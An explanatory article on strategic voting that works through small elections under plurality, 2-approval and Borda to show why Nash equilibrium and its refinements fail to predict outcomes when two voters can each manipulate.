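# Nash equilibrium as a prediction of how people vote, and where it fails when several voters can manipulate at once

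## How a vote becomes a game

Strategic voting means casting a ballot that differs from one's real preferences in order to get a better result. For example, a supporter of a small party might vote for the less bad of the two large ones. Social choice theory studies strategic voting because an election is a procedure for turning a group's separate preferences into one decision, and game theory studies it because each voter's result depends partly on how the others vote. Researchers have modelled elections as games since at least the late 1960s. They most often predict the outcome with the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

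Nash equilibrium can fail to predict how people vote when two or more voters could each improve the result for themselves by voting insincerely. There are then often several equilibria, and the theory gives no reason for one of these voters rather than another to act. If they all act, the result may be worse for every one of them. This can happen even with four voters and three candidates.

### Ballots, profiles and voting rules

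In most of this literature, a ballot ranks all the candidates from best to worst, with no ties. The candidates may be politicians, restaurants or dates for a meeting. A profile is a list with one ranking for each voter, and a voting rule picks one winner from any profile. Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, also assume that voters fill in their ballots privately or all at the same moment, so nobody can see how the others voted before voting.

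Most of the examples below use rules that award points and elect the candidate with the highest total:

- Plurality gives one point to the first choice on each ballot.
- k-approval gives one point to each of the top k choices on a ballot. Plurality is therefore 1-approval. With three candidates, 2-approval amounts to a vote against whoever comes last on the ballot.
- Borda gives m − j points to the candidate in place j, where m is the number of candidates. With three candidates a ballot is worth 2, 1 and 0 points.

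Candidates can tie on points, so a rule that must produce one winner needs a way to break ties. The usual method is to announce a fixed order of the candidates beforehand and elect the top-scoring candidate who comes earliest in it. Every single-winner rule needs something similar. Endriss (2023), in the lecture slides *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, points out that with two voters and two candidates, no single-winner rule can treat both voters alike and both candidates alike. If each voter backs a different candidate, something other than the votes has to determine the winner.

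The choice of voting rule can matter as much as the votes. The profile below comes from *Cognitive Hierarchy and Voting Manipulation* (Elkind, Grandi and colleagues, 2018).

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | b | b | a | c |
| Second choice | c | c | c | b |
| Third choice | a | a | b | a |

Let the tie-breaking order be a, then b, then c. The three rules give these totals:

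| Rule | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | 2 | 1 | b |
| 2-approval | 1 | 3 | 4 | c |
| Borda | 2 | 5 | 5 | b, on the tie-break |

Elkind and colleagues study these voters under 2-approval, where candidate c wins because all four voters rank c first or second.

### Sincere and manipulative votes

A sincere vote is a ballot that reports the voter's true ranking. Any other ballot is insincere, and most insincere ballots don't help the voter. A manipulative vote is an insincere ballot that gives the voter a better winner when everyone else votes sincerely. Formally, let V be the profile of true rankings and R(V) the winner when everyone reports them. Voter i has a manipulative vote if replacing only i's ranking in V with some other ranking produces a winner whom i prefers to R(V). A voter with at least one such ballot is a manipulator at that profile. The term implies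 no blame, since it applies whether or not the voter casts that ballot.

Conitzer and Walsh give a small example of manipulation in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. Three voters use plurality, with ties broken alphabetically. Voter 1 votes for a and voter 2 for b. Voter 3 prefers c to b and b to a. If voter 3 votes sincerely for c, all three candidates tie and a, voter 3's last choice, wins. If voter 3 votes for b instead, b wins by two votes to one.

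Borda allows a different kind of manipulation, in which a voter keeps their favourite first but ranks its rival lower than they sincerely would. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates x, y, z, w and two others rank them w, x, y, z. Sincere ballots give x 7 points and w 6, so x wins. If one of the two supporters of w moves x from second place to last, x falls to 5 points and w wins with 6.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

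Almost every voting rule sometimes gives a voter an opportunity to manipulate, as in these examples. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that accept every possible profile of rankings and return a single winner without using chance. Under such a rule, a voter is a dictator if the winner is always that voter's favourite among the candidates who can win. The theorem is that if at least three candidates can win, each at some profile, and no voter is a dictator, then some voter has a manipulative vote in at least one profile.

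Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured the result in a 1961 paper, according to Salles in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*. Gibbard gave the first general proof in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973). Mark Satterthwaite reached the result independently in his doctoral thesis and published a version in 1975.

Every condition is needed. With only two possible winners, simple majority voting is immune, since an insincere ballot can only help the candidate its voter likes less. The theorem also requires the rule to accept every ranking. Suppose the candidates lie along a line and each voter likes candidates less the further they lie from a favourite in either direction. Then an odd number of voters can each name a favourite and elect the median one, and nobody has a reason to lie. A voter whose favourite lies to the right of the median can change the winner only by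 naming someone to the left of it, which moves the winner further away. Rules that use chance can also be immune, but the options are limited. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice gives nobody a reason to lie, but Conitzer and Walsh report a later theorem of Gibbard's under which every immune rule that uses chance is a lottery over two crude kinds of rule, those in which at most one voter's ballot counts and those in which at most two candidates can win.

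The theorem is a limited guide to behaviour. It guarantees that at least one manipulable profile exists, but gives no indication of how common such profiles are. It also relies on the definition of a manipulative vote, which assumes that one voter deviates while all the others stay sincere.

That proviso makes no difference to the theorem. A rule is free of manipulation only if a sincere ballot serves each voter at least as well as any other, whatever ballots the rest cast, because every combination of those ballots is the sincere profile of some possible electorate. The proviso does matter to anyone who finds a manipulator in a particular electorate and predicts that this person will vote insincerely, because the manipulator's calculation assumes that the other voters will cast ballots matching their true rankings. Smaal (2019), in *Strategic manipulation in voting under higher-order reasoning*,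 calls manipulators who think this way naive, and notes that the assumption makes manipulation unrealistically easy, since a lone manipulator with full information runs no risk. If a second voter also manipulates, the first voter's calculation is based on the wrong ballots.

### Players, strategies and preferences

Gibbard derived the result on voting from a broader theorem about what he called game forms. A game form specifies the actions available to each player and the outcome of each combination of actions, but not how the players value the outcomes. A voting rule is a game form in which the actions are ballots. Gibbard showed that, trivial cases aside, no game form can guarantee every player an action that is best whatever the others do. Some voters therefore sometimes have to consider how others will vote to choose their best ballot.

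Adding the voters' preferences to the game form completes the game. A game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and each player's preferences over all combinations of strategies. In an election, the players are voters and the strategies are the ballots they may submit. A voter prefers whichever combination of ballots elects the candidate they rank higher, and is indifferent between combinations that elect the same candidate. With three candidates there are six rankings, but the result under 2-approval depends only on which two candidates each voter ranks in the top two places. Each voter therefore has three ballots that differ in effect: approve a and b, a and c, or b and c. Four voters can combine these in 81 ways.

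Under this definition voters care only about who wins. Real people may also dislike misreporting their views, and Elkind and colleagues call voters who always report their true ranking ideological. The model can include them by making the sincere ballot their only strategy. *Gibbard–Satterthwaite Games for k-Approval Voting Rules* (Grandi, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) builds on this idea by deriving a family of games from a single profile, depending on which voters are willing to be strategic and which insincere ballots they consider. A voter who could manipulate might refuse on moral grounds or fail to work out how.

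The model also needs an assumption about what voters know. Slinko and White state the usual one, that each voter knows everybody's true preferences but only his or her own voting intentions. Few electorates know this much about one another, but the assumption limits each voter's uncertainty to how the others will vote.

Game theorists usually express preferences as numbers, called utilities, which record how strongly a player wants each outcome. Voting theorists mostly use only rankings. According to *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021), this is mainly because comparing candidates two at a time is much easier than putting a number on each, though few people dispute that preferences differ in strength. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) likewise treats collecting such numbers as inherently prone to error. Ranked ballots also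 have no space for strength of preference, so a profile contains only orderings.

Rankings omit how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. Anshelevich and colleagues give the example of an electorate split evenly between a and b. Suppose the supporters of a are almost indifferent and value each candidate at about 1/2, while the supporters of b value b at 1 and a at 0. With n voters, the total value of a is then about n/4 and that of b about 3n/4, but the rankings show only an even split.

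When a ballot's outcome is uncertain, a voter's ranking of the candidates may not be enough to predict the vote. Conitzer and Walsh consider a voter who ranks a, b, c and must choose between b for certain and an even chance of a or c. If the voter's utilities are 3, 2 and 0, the certainty is better, 2 against 1.5. If they are 3, 1 and 0, the gamble is better, 1.5 against 1. Elkind and colleagues therefore don't use average payoffs, and instead compare how ballots do against each combination of ballots the others might cast. Some models, including an influential one that Roger Myerson and Robert Weber published in 1993, do assign utilities to voters. They can evaluate gambles directly, but they have to assume numbers that nobody has observed.

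### Four voters who must approve two candidates

Elkind and colleagues introduce 2-approval with a group of friends choosing a restaurant, where each friend names two cuisines. The four voters in the earlier table could be such a group. Voters 1 and 2 rank the candidates b, c, a, voter 3 ranks them a, c, b, and voter 4 ranks them c, b, a. When all four vote sincerely, c wins with 4 points, while b gets 3 and a gets 1.

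Voter 1 would rather have b. There is no way to give b more support, because voter 1 already approves b, but the second approval is currently going to c, the very candidate who stands in b's way. The rule requires two names, so taking the point from c means giving it to a. Suppose voter 1 does this while the others stay sincere:

| Ballots | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sincere | 1 | 3 | 4 | c |
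| Voter 1 approves b and a, the rest sincere | 2 | 3 | 3 | b, on the tie-break |

Candidates b and c now tie on 3 points, and b wins because it comes before c in the fixed order. If the order placed c before b, c would still win after voter 1's change.

So voter 1 is a manipulator, and this is the only useful change available, since approving a and c would leave c on 4 points. Voter 2 has the same ranking and ballot options, and so can make b win in the same way. The other two voters can't gain by changing their ballots. Voter 4's favourite is already winning. Voter 3 wants a, who is too far behind to win with one changed ballot, and either of voter 3's other two ballots would elect b, whom voter 3 likes least.

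Voter 1 moves a point from c to a, the candidate whom voters 1 and 2 both like least. If only one of them does this, a reaches 2 points and still trails. But they vote without seeing each other's ballots, and each has the same reason to approve a in place of c. If both do, a reaches 3 points.

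## Nash equilibrium and why an election has so many

That ties a with b, and a wins because it comes first in the tie-breaking order. Voters 1 and 2 both get their last choice. To predict a vote like this, one has to ask whether each voter's actual ballot makes sense given the others. The usual test is Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950.

Let B be any profile of ballots and R(B) the winner it produces. B is a Nash equilibrium if every ballot in it is a best response to the others, meaning that no voter can get a winner they prefer to R(B) by changing only their own ballot. This is a weak condition, because a ballot can be a best response without helping the voter who cast it, or even affecting the result.

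The sincere profile is therefore an equilibrium exactly when it contains no manipulators. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then means that, under every rule that meets its conditions, there is some electorate for which sincere voting is not an equilibrium. The four voters choosing by 2-approval are one such electorate. The theorem does not determine what the equilibria are in such a case, or how many there are.

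Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies, which in an election means that a voter chooses among ballots at random with set probabilities. The equilibria below all use pure strategies, meaning that each voter chooses one ballot with certainty, and most elections have a great many of them.

### When no single ballot matters

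Suppose three voters all rank x last but all vote for x under plurality. If one switches, x still wins two to one, so nobody can improve the result alone and this is an equilibrium. The argument needs at least three voters, because with two a switch would produce a tie. Elkind, Markakis and colleagues note in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* (2014) that with three or more voters every candidate wins in some equilibrium, whatever the voters' preferences.

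A voter who switches from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap by two votes, so a candidate who leads by three or more still wins after any single voter changes their ballot. Every combination of ballots with a lead that large is an equilibrium, even if the vote isn't unanimous and most voters would prefer another candidate.

*Empirical Analysis of Plurality Election Equilibria* (Thompson, Lev and colleagues, 2013) counts the equilibria in simulated plurality elections with ten voters and five candidates. Each election had 9,765,625 possible combinations of votes, and over a million of them were equilibria.

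Grandi and colleagues avoid equilibria of this kind by letting only manipulators vote insincerely. Here every voter is a player.

### A bad equilibrium for the four voters

The same thing can happen under 2-approval. Suppose voters 1 and 2 approve a and b, while voters 3 and 4 approve a and c. Candidate a wins with 4 points to 2 each for b and c, although voters 1, 2 and 4 all rank a last. Each voter has two other ballots, and none of them changes the winner:

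| Who changes | New ballot | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 or 2 | b and c | 3 | 2 | 3 | a, on the tie-break |
| Voter 1 or 2 | a and c | 4 | 1 | 3 | a |
| Voter 3 or 4 | b and c | 3 | 3 | 2 | a, on the tie-break |
| Voter 3 or 4 | a and b | 4 | 3 | 1 | a |

By the same check, 16 of the 81 combinations of ballots are equilibria. Candidate a wins in eight of them, b in seven and c in one. So Nash equilibrium alone doesn't rule out any candidate, even in an election this small.

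In the equilibrium that elects c, voters 1 and 2 vote sincerely and voters 3 and 4 approve a and c. Voter 4 gains nothing directly by approving a instead of b, since c wins either way. But voter 4's approval of a stops voter 1 from manipulating, because if voter 1 now switched an approval from c to a, a would win.

Game theorists have proposed many refinements, which are extra conditions meant to discard the implausible equilibria and keep the rest.

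### Removing dominated ballots

One ballot weakly dominates another if it never gives its voter a worse result, whatever the others do, and sometimes gives a better one. A natural refinement of Nash equilibrium assumes that nobody casts a weakly dominated ballot. This works well with two candidates, where it leaves each voter only the sincere ballot.

Ruling out dominated ballots does much less when there are three candidates. In *On stable outcomes of approval, plurality, and negative plurality games*, De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and Pimienta (2015) study a rule under which each voter votes against one candidate, as the four voters in effect do. They point out that each voter has two undominated ballots, one against their last choice and one against their second choice.

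All four ballots in the bad equilibrium pass this test. Voter 1's approval of a and b is the only ballot that elects b when the others are sincere. Voter 4's approval of a and c is the only ballot that elects c when the other three all approve b and c. Voter 3 votes sincerely. Removing dominated ballots cuts the number of equilibria from 16 to six, but a still wins in one, b in four and c in one.

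Dominated ballots can be removed repeatedly, because a ballot that was useful only against a discarded ballot may now be dominated itself. Robin Farquharson proposed this in 1969. Voter 4's approval of a and c helped only if voter 3 approved b and c. That ballot leaves out voter 3's favourite, so it is removed in the first round. After the second round, voters 3 and 4 have only their sincere ballots left, and the bad equilibrium disappears. Voters 1 and 2 still have two ballots each, and no further round removes any of them.

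Repetition helps less under plurality. According to Messner and Polborn (2005), in *Robust Political Equilibria under Plurality and Runoff Rule*, Amrita Dhillon and Ben Lockwood showed that with three candidates it can settle on a single winner only if at least two-thirds of the voters agree on who is worst. Messner and Polborn illustrate the problem with eleven voters:

| | 6 voters | 3 voters | 2 voters |
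|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | z | y | x |
| Second choice | x | x | y |
| Third choice | y | z | z |

A majority of the eleven voters rank z first, so z wins if everyone votes sincerely. But all eleven voting for x is also an equilibrium. None of those ballots is dominated, because under plurality with three candidates the only dominated ballot is a vote for one's last choice, and x is nobody's last choice.

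The paper also describes an equilibrium that elects y, whom six of the eleven voters rank last. Those six split evenly between x and z while the other five vote for y, who wins with five votes to three each. This is an equilibrium only if ties between x and y go to y. Under the random tie-breaking that the paper assumes, either of the two y voters who prefer x could gain by switching to x and forcing a tie at four votes each.

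In the simulated elections that Thompson and colleagues studied, one round of removal still left more than 100,000 equilibria each.

### A slight preference for sincerity or for staying at home

Many of these equilibria rely on people voting against their own preferences for no reason. Suppose voters get a little satisfaction from voting sincerely, too little to outweigh any change of winner. Then a voter will vote insincerely only if a sincere ballot would produce a winner they like less. The bad equilibrium is no longer an equilibrium, because voter 1 could vote sincerely without changing the result. Only two of the 16 equilibria remain. In each, exactly one of voters 1 and 2 manipulates, and b wins.

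Thompson and colleagues tested this assumption on 1,000 elections with ten voters, five candidates and randomly chosen preferences. A voter's utility was 5 if their favourite won, 4 for their second choice and so on down to 1, plus a millionth of a unit for a sincere ballot. A standard table of the payoffs in one such game would need nearly 98 million entries, so they used a compact encoding that exploits the fact that only vote totals matter. The assumption had a large effect:

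| Assumption | Pure-strategy equilibria per election |
|---|---|
| None | over 1,000,000 |
| No weakly dominated ballots | over 100,000 |
| Small gain from a sincere vote | 30 or fewer, with a median of 3 |

The remaining equilibria were also better on average. The sincere winner won in 42% of them, compared with 22% without the assumption, which is close to the 20% expected by chance. Sincere voting was an equilibrium in 63% of the elections, and the candidate with the lowest total utility could win in equilibrium in only 7%.

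But the assumption left a single possible winner in just 4.4% of the elections, and 1.1% had no pure-strategy equilibrium. Elections without an equilibrium of this kind were much more common when the number of voters was odd.

In a second experiment, each voter knew their own ranking but only the probabilities of the six rankings the others might have. In most of the 50 elections, every pair of candidates had an equilibrium in which everyone voted for one of the two. The preference for sincerity ruled out unanimous votes for a disliked candidate, but equilibria still differed in which two candidates were the serious ones.

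Other models assume lazy voters, who would rather abstain if their vote makes no difference. Elkind, Markakis and colleagues compare the two assumptions in a plurality election with four voters, where ties go to x, then y, then z. One voter ranks the candidates y, z, x and the other three rank them z, y, x. If the voters slightly prefer sincerity, the only equilibrium is for everyone to vote sincerely, and z wins three to one. If they are lazy, the only equilibrium is for y's supporter to vote for y and the other three to abstain. A single vote for z would only create a tie, which y wins, so no supporter of z gains by voting alone.

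Whenever lazy voters reach an equilibrium with one candidate strictly ahead, exactly one person has voted, because a second voter could have stayed at home without changing the winner. Laziness is therefore a poor explanation for elections with high turnout.

Neither assumption affects equilibria in which every ballot matters. In an example from De Sinopoli and colleagues, an even number of voters, at least four, all rank a first. Half rank b second and the other half c. Suppose the first half votes for b and the second half for c under plurality with random tie-breaking. Then b and c tie, and a gets no votes. Any voter who switched to a would break the tie in favour of their last choice. Changing their ballot alone would make any voter worse off, so this is an equilibrium even though they would all prefer a.

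A similar case arises when each voter votes against one candidate. Everyone ranks c last, but a third of the voters vote against a, a third against b and a third against c, which produces a three-way tie. De Sinopoli and colleagues choose utilities for which any voter who changed their ballot would be worse off, so the tie is an equilibrium in which c wins one time in three.

### Trembling hands

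Another way to discourage pointless ballots is to suppose that voters sometimes make mistakes. In 1975, Reinhard Selten proposed keeping only equilibria in which each strategy remains a best response when the other players have a small chance of choosing something by mistake, however small that chance becomes. *Trembling Hand Equilibria of Plurality Voting* (Obraztsova, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2016) applies a version of this idea to plurality with random tie-breaking. In this version, a voter who makes a mistake is equally likely to vote for any of the other candidates.

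Suppose three voters all prefer a to b but intend to vote for b, and each independently votes for a by mistake with probability ε. For any one voter, the probability that exactly one of the other two votes for a is 2ε(1 − ε). The voter's choice affects the result only in that case, so voting for a is better, and the unanimous vote for b is not a trembling-hand equilibrium.

The same reasoning rules out the bad equilibrium under 2-approval. If exactly one other voter makes a mistake, voter 1's sincere ballot never gives a worse result than approving a and b, and it sometimes gives a better one. For instance, if voter 3 mistakenly approves b and c, then b wins if voter 1 votes sincerely, and a wins if voter 1 approves a and b. Two simultaneous mistakes are too rare to outweigh this advantage.

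Many equilibria survive, however. Obraztsova and colleagues show that if a majority prefers x to y, but at least three voters prefer y to x, there is a trembling-hand equilibrium in which everyone votes for x or y and x wins. In a large electorate, almost any candidate can therefore win in equilibrium. The main exception is a Condorcet loser, who would lose to every rival head to head.

The refinement can also remove too much. Obraztsova and colleagues give an example with nine voters and six candidates. Each voter assigns 100 to their favourite and 5 down to 1 to the others, in order:

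| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | a, b, c, d, e, f |
| 1 | b, c, d, a, e, f |
| 1 | f, e, a, d, c, b |
| 1 | c, b, d, e, f, a |

Six of the nine voters agree completely, yet checking each case shows that there is no trembling-hand equilibrium in pure strategies. The guarantee doesn't apply because, for every pair of candidates, fewer than three voters disagree with the majority.

### When voters can change their ballots together

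A Nash equilibrium requires only that no voter can gain by changing their ballot alone. Robert Aumann's strong equilibrium, from 1959, requires that no group of voters can change their ballots together and all benefit. This rules out all eight of the equilibria that elect a in the four-voter game. If voters 1 and 2 both approve b and c, a has at most 2 of the 8 points, so b or c must have at least 3, and voters 1 and 2 prefer either to a. Strong equilibrium also rules out the plurality example in which everyone's favourite gets no votes, since all the voters could switch to a.

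Many elections have no strong equilibrium. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Under plurality, whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate and can elect that candidate by voting together. If a wins, for example, the second and third voters both prefer c.

Blagojević and Schütte (2026), in *Existence of Multilateral Nash Equilibria for Families of Games*, measure how large a group an equilibrium can withstand. They require that when any k players change their strategies together, none of them gains, even at the others' expense. In one of their examples, the voters are also the candidates, and each wants only to win. If all five voters choose voter 1, no two of them can change the winner. If only four choose voter 1, no single voter can change the winner. But if the fifth vote is for one of voter 1's supporters, that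 supporter can win by switching to themselves along with one other supporter.

Coalition-proof equilibrium, which Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston introduced in 1986, is less demanding than strong equilibrium. A joint change counts against an outcome only if no smaller group within the coalition would then want to break the agreement. Messner and Polborn combine this idea with a small chance that each vote goes uncounted. In their model, voters with the same ranking follow a leader's recommendation, and leaders can make agreements with one another. In every equilibrium, at most two candidates get votes.

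They also prove that a candidate is the only possible winner if more voters rank that candidate first than prefer any given rival to that candidate. In the eleven-voter example, six voters rank z first and only five prefer x or y to z, so z must win.

Coordination of this kind would not help voters 1 and 2, who have the same ranking but need to cast different ballots. A single recommendation to both would make them cast the same one. The two equilibria in which only one of them manipulates are both strong, so requiring group stability doesn't rule out either one.

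### Voting in sequence

Voters could avoid the problem by voting one at a time, each seeing the ballots already cast. The usual solution for such games is subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires every voter's choice to be a best response after any sequence of earlier ballots, including sequences that never occur. We can find it by working backwards from the last voter's best ballot in each possible situation to the second-to-last voter's, and so on.

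If the four voters vote in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the winner is b. Voter 1 can either vote sincerely or approve a and b, and voter 2 then casts the other of those two ballots. If they vote in the reverse order, the winner is c. Voters 4 and 3 both approve a and c. Candidate b can then reach at most 2 points, too few to win, so voters 2 and 1 settle for c. Voting in sequence gives one outcome for each order, but the outcome can differ between orders.

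Working backwards soon becomes a large computation. With ten voters, five candidates and the option of abstaining, there are over 60 million possible sequences of ballots. In *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstention* (September 2026), Elkind proved that there is probably no fast shortcut for one version of the problem, in which voting has a small cost, ties are broken at random, and each voter may vote only for candidates down to a stated place in their ranking.

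Elkind showed that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a given candidate is among the winners in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Such problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe they have no fast general solution.

The proof, whose construction Elkind credits to the AI model Astra, turns a logical formula into an election. Each early voter represents a variable, and makes it true by voting or false by abstaining. Some of these voters want the formula to be true and others want it to be false. The later voters elect a particular candidate alone if the formula is false, and produce a large tie if it is true. Predicting the result therefore means working out which side wins, which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

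Yvo Desmedt and Elkind conjectured in 2010 that the same is true when voters may vote for any candidate, but that case remains open. A related result in *The Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Primary Elections* (2026) is that deciding whether a multi-stage primary has a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium is PSPACE-complete when the number of stages can vary.

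## Two voters who can each change the winner

Voters 1 and 2 can avoid the problem by voting in sequence, because the later voter sees the earlier ballot. In most elections nobody sees any ballots before the count, so voters 1 and 2 must each choose without knowing what the other will do. With four voters, the resulting game is small enough to solve by hand.

### Why voters 3 and 4 can stay out of it

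Voters 3 and 4 cannot improve on the sincere result, which Elkind and colleagues take as a good reason for voter 1 to expect sincere ballots from both. But this reason applies only when everyone else is sincere, and voter 4 might vote differently if a manipulation seemed likely. The table below therefore gives the winner for every ballot that voter 3 or voter 4 could cast while the other votes sincerely.

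| Ballot | Neither 1 nor 2 manipulates | One of them does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 3 approves a and c (sincere) | c | b | a |
| Voter 3 approves either other pair | b | b | b |
| Voter 4 approves b and c (sincere) | c | b | a |
| Voter 4 approves a and c | c | a | a |
| Voter 4 approves a and b | b | a | a |

Voter 3 ranks b last, and b always wins if voter 3 votes insincerely. Voter 4 ranks the candidates c, b, a, and in every column the sincere ballot does at least as well for voter 4 as the other two. So voters 3 and 4 have no reason to vote insincerely, whatever they expect from voters 1 and 2.

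Voters who would not gain by manipulating on their own can still block those who would. Grandi and colleagues describe a plurality election in which four candidates, a, b, d and w, have one vote each and w wins the tie. Voters 1 and 2 both rank w last, and either could elect the other's favourite by giving it a second vote. Voter 4 voted for d but ranks w second. If voter 4 switches to w, w has two votes, and neither voter 1 nor voter 2 can defeat w alone. Grandi and colleagues call such a vote a countermanipulation, and an analysis of that election has to include voter 4 as a player.

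### The table and its two pure equilibria

Voters 1 and 2 each have two reasonable ballots. They can vote sincerely, approving b and c, or manipulate, approving b and a. Their third ballot leaves out their favourite and never does better than a sincere one. That leaves four cases:

| | Voter 2 is sincere | Voter 2 manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1 is sincere** | **c wins** (a 1, b 3, c 4) | **b wins** on the tie-break (a 2, b 3, c 3) |
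| **Voter 1 manipulates** | **b wins** on the tie-break (a 2, b 3, c 3) | **a wins** on the tie-break (a 3, b 3, c 2) |

Candidate b has 3 points in every case, and each manipulation moves one point from c to a.

The game has two pure equilibria, one in which only voter 1 manipulates and one in which only voter 2 does. In both, the winner is b, the favourite of both voters, so neither can gain by switching. If both vote sincerely, c wins, and either could elect b instead by manipulating. If both manipulate, a wins, and either could elect b instead by returning to a sincere ballot.

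### Why neither voter knows whether to act

The two voters have the same ranking, so they want the same result. If they could talk, they would only need to agree on a candidate, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement.

If the two voters don't talk, each has to guess what the other will do. If voter 1 knows that voter 2 always votes sincerely, manipulating is the obvious choice. But suppose voter 1 knows only that voter 2 is in the same position. Voter 1 might expect voter 2 to stay sincere, and so manipulate. Voter 2 can reason the same way, and if both manipulate, a wins. If both are cautious and vote sincerely, c wins. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, makes the general point that when two equilibria differ only in which player does what, any argument for one is equally an argument for the other.

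The difficulty isn't peculiar to 2-approval. Slinko (2019), in *Beyond Gibbard and Satterthwaite*, gives a Borda election in which two voters rank the candidates a, b, c, a third ranks them b, c, a and a fourth c, b, a. Ties go to a, then b, then c. Changing the last two places on one or both of the first two ballots has this effect:

| Voters who rank a, c, b instead of a, b, c | a | b | c | Winner |
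|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 5 | 3 | b |
| One | 4 | 4 | 4 | a, on the tie-break |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 5 | c |

If only one of the two voters manipulates, the favourite of both wins, but if both manipulate, their last choice wins. Slinko notes that the voters cannot work out from the rankings which of the two equilibria to play. An opinion poll would not help, since it would only confirm that two people have this ranking, which both already know.

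### The equilibrium in which both voters take a chance

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each voter manipulates with some probability. Finding it requires utilities, so let b be worth 1 to both voters, c worth x and a worth 0, where x lies between 0 and 1. If x is close to 1, the voters hardly mind getting c instead of b.

Suppose voter 2 manipulates with probability q. Voter 1's average utility is then:

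- q + (1 − q)x for a sincere vote, which elects b if voter 2 manipulates and c otherwise;
- 1 − q for a manipulative vote, which elects b if voter 2 is sincere and a otherwise.

Voter 1 will choose at random only if the two are equal, which gives

q = (1 − x) / (2 − x).

If voter 2 seems more likely than this to manipulate, voter 1 does better by voting sincerely. The same calculation applies to voter 2, so in the mixed equilibrium each manipulates with probability (1 − x)/(2 − x). For x = 0.5 this is 1/3. Both are then sincere with probability 4/9, exactly one manipulates with probability 4/9, and both manipulate with probability 1/9. The results for other values of x are:

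| Value of c to the voters (x) | Probability that each manipulates | c wins | b wins | a wins | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4/9 | 31% | 49% | 20% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 44% | 44% | 11% | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 1/6 | 69% | 28% | 3% | 0.83 |

Average utility is 1/(2 − x), which is always higher than the x that both voters would get from voting sincerely but lower than the 1 they would get in either pure equilibrium.

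Rankings alone give a rougher prediction. Whatever x is, each voter manipulates less than half the time, so b wins less than half the time and a wins less than a quarter of the time. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) goes further and uses a version of mixed equilibrium that needs only rankings.

One argument for the mixed equilibrium is that it alone treats the two voters alike. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed that a theory should select an equilibrium only if renaming the players or strategies leaves it unchanged. Both pure equilibria fail this test, because each turns into the other when voters 1 and 2 swap names. A theory that treats identical voters identically must therefore predict that a, the last choice of both, sometimes wins.

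The mixed equilibrium also gives the two voters the best result they can get by following the same rule. If both manipulate with probability q, their average utility is (1 − q)²x + 2q(1 − q), which is highest at q = (1 − x)/(2 − x). Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove a general version of this for games in which all players always receive the same payoff. If the players are interchangeable and all use the strategy that is best when everyone uses it, no player can gain by switching alone.

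One of their examples has two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If both taxis have to follow the same strategy, the best they can do is each toss a coin, for an average payoff of 1.5. The voters' best probability is lower than the taxis' one half because electing a is a worse failure for them than electing c.

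Emmons and colleagues also show that such an equilibrium is fragile, because players can all gain by moving away from it together in different directions. At x = 0.5, if voter 1 manipulates with probability 1/2 and voter 2 with probability 1/6, average utility rises from 0.67 to 0.71. It reaches 1 if voter 1 always manipulates and voter 2 never does. But the voters would have to know which of them should move in which direction, which they couldn't work out in the first place.

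The mixed equilibrium is less convincing when the voters share a ranking but differ in how strongly they feel. Suppose c is worth 0.8 to voter 1 and 0.2 to voter 2. Each voter's probability of manipulating has to leave the other indifferent, so it depends on the other's utilities. Voter 1 manipulates with probability 4/9, and voter 2, who has far more to gain, with probability 1/6. One would expect real voters to manipulate more often when they have more to gain.

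### When the two voters want different winners

In the 2-approval and Borda examples, the two manipulators agree on who should win. In *Games Gibbard–Satterthwaite Manipulators Play*, Elkind, Grandi and colleagues describe a plurality election in which the two manipulators disagree. Ties go to a, then b, then c.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | a | b | c | c |
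| Second choice | b | a | a | b |
| Third choice | c | c | b | a |

Sincere voting elects c with two votes. Voters 3 and 4 have their favourite and no reason to change. Voters 1 and 2 both rank c last, and either can defeat c by voting for the other's favourite:

| | Voter 2 votes for b (sincere) | Voter 2 votes for a |
|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1 votes for a (sincere)** | **c wins** (a 1, b 1, c 2) | **a wins** on the tie-break (a 2, b 0, c 2) |
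| **Voter 1 votes for b** | **b wins** on the tie-break (a 0, b 2, c 2) | **c wins** (a 1, b 1, c 2) |

There are again two pure equilibria, and exactly one voter manipulates in each. But here the manipulator gets their second choice while the other voter gets their favourite, so each wants the other to manipulate. If both manipulate, they swap votes and c still wins.

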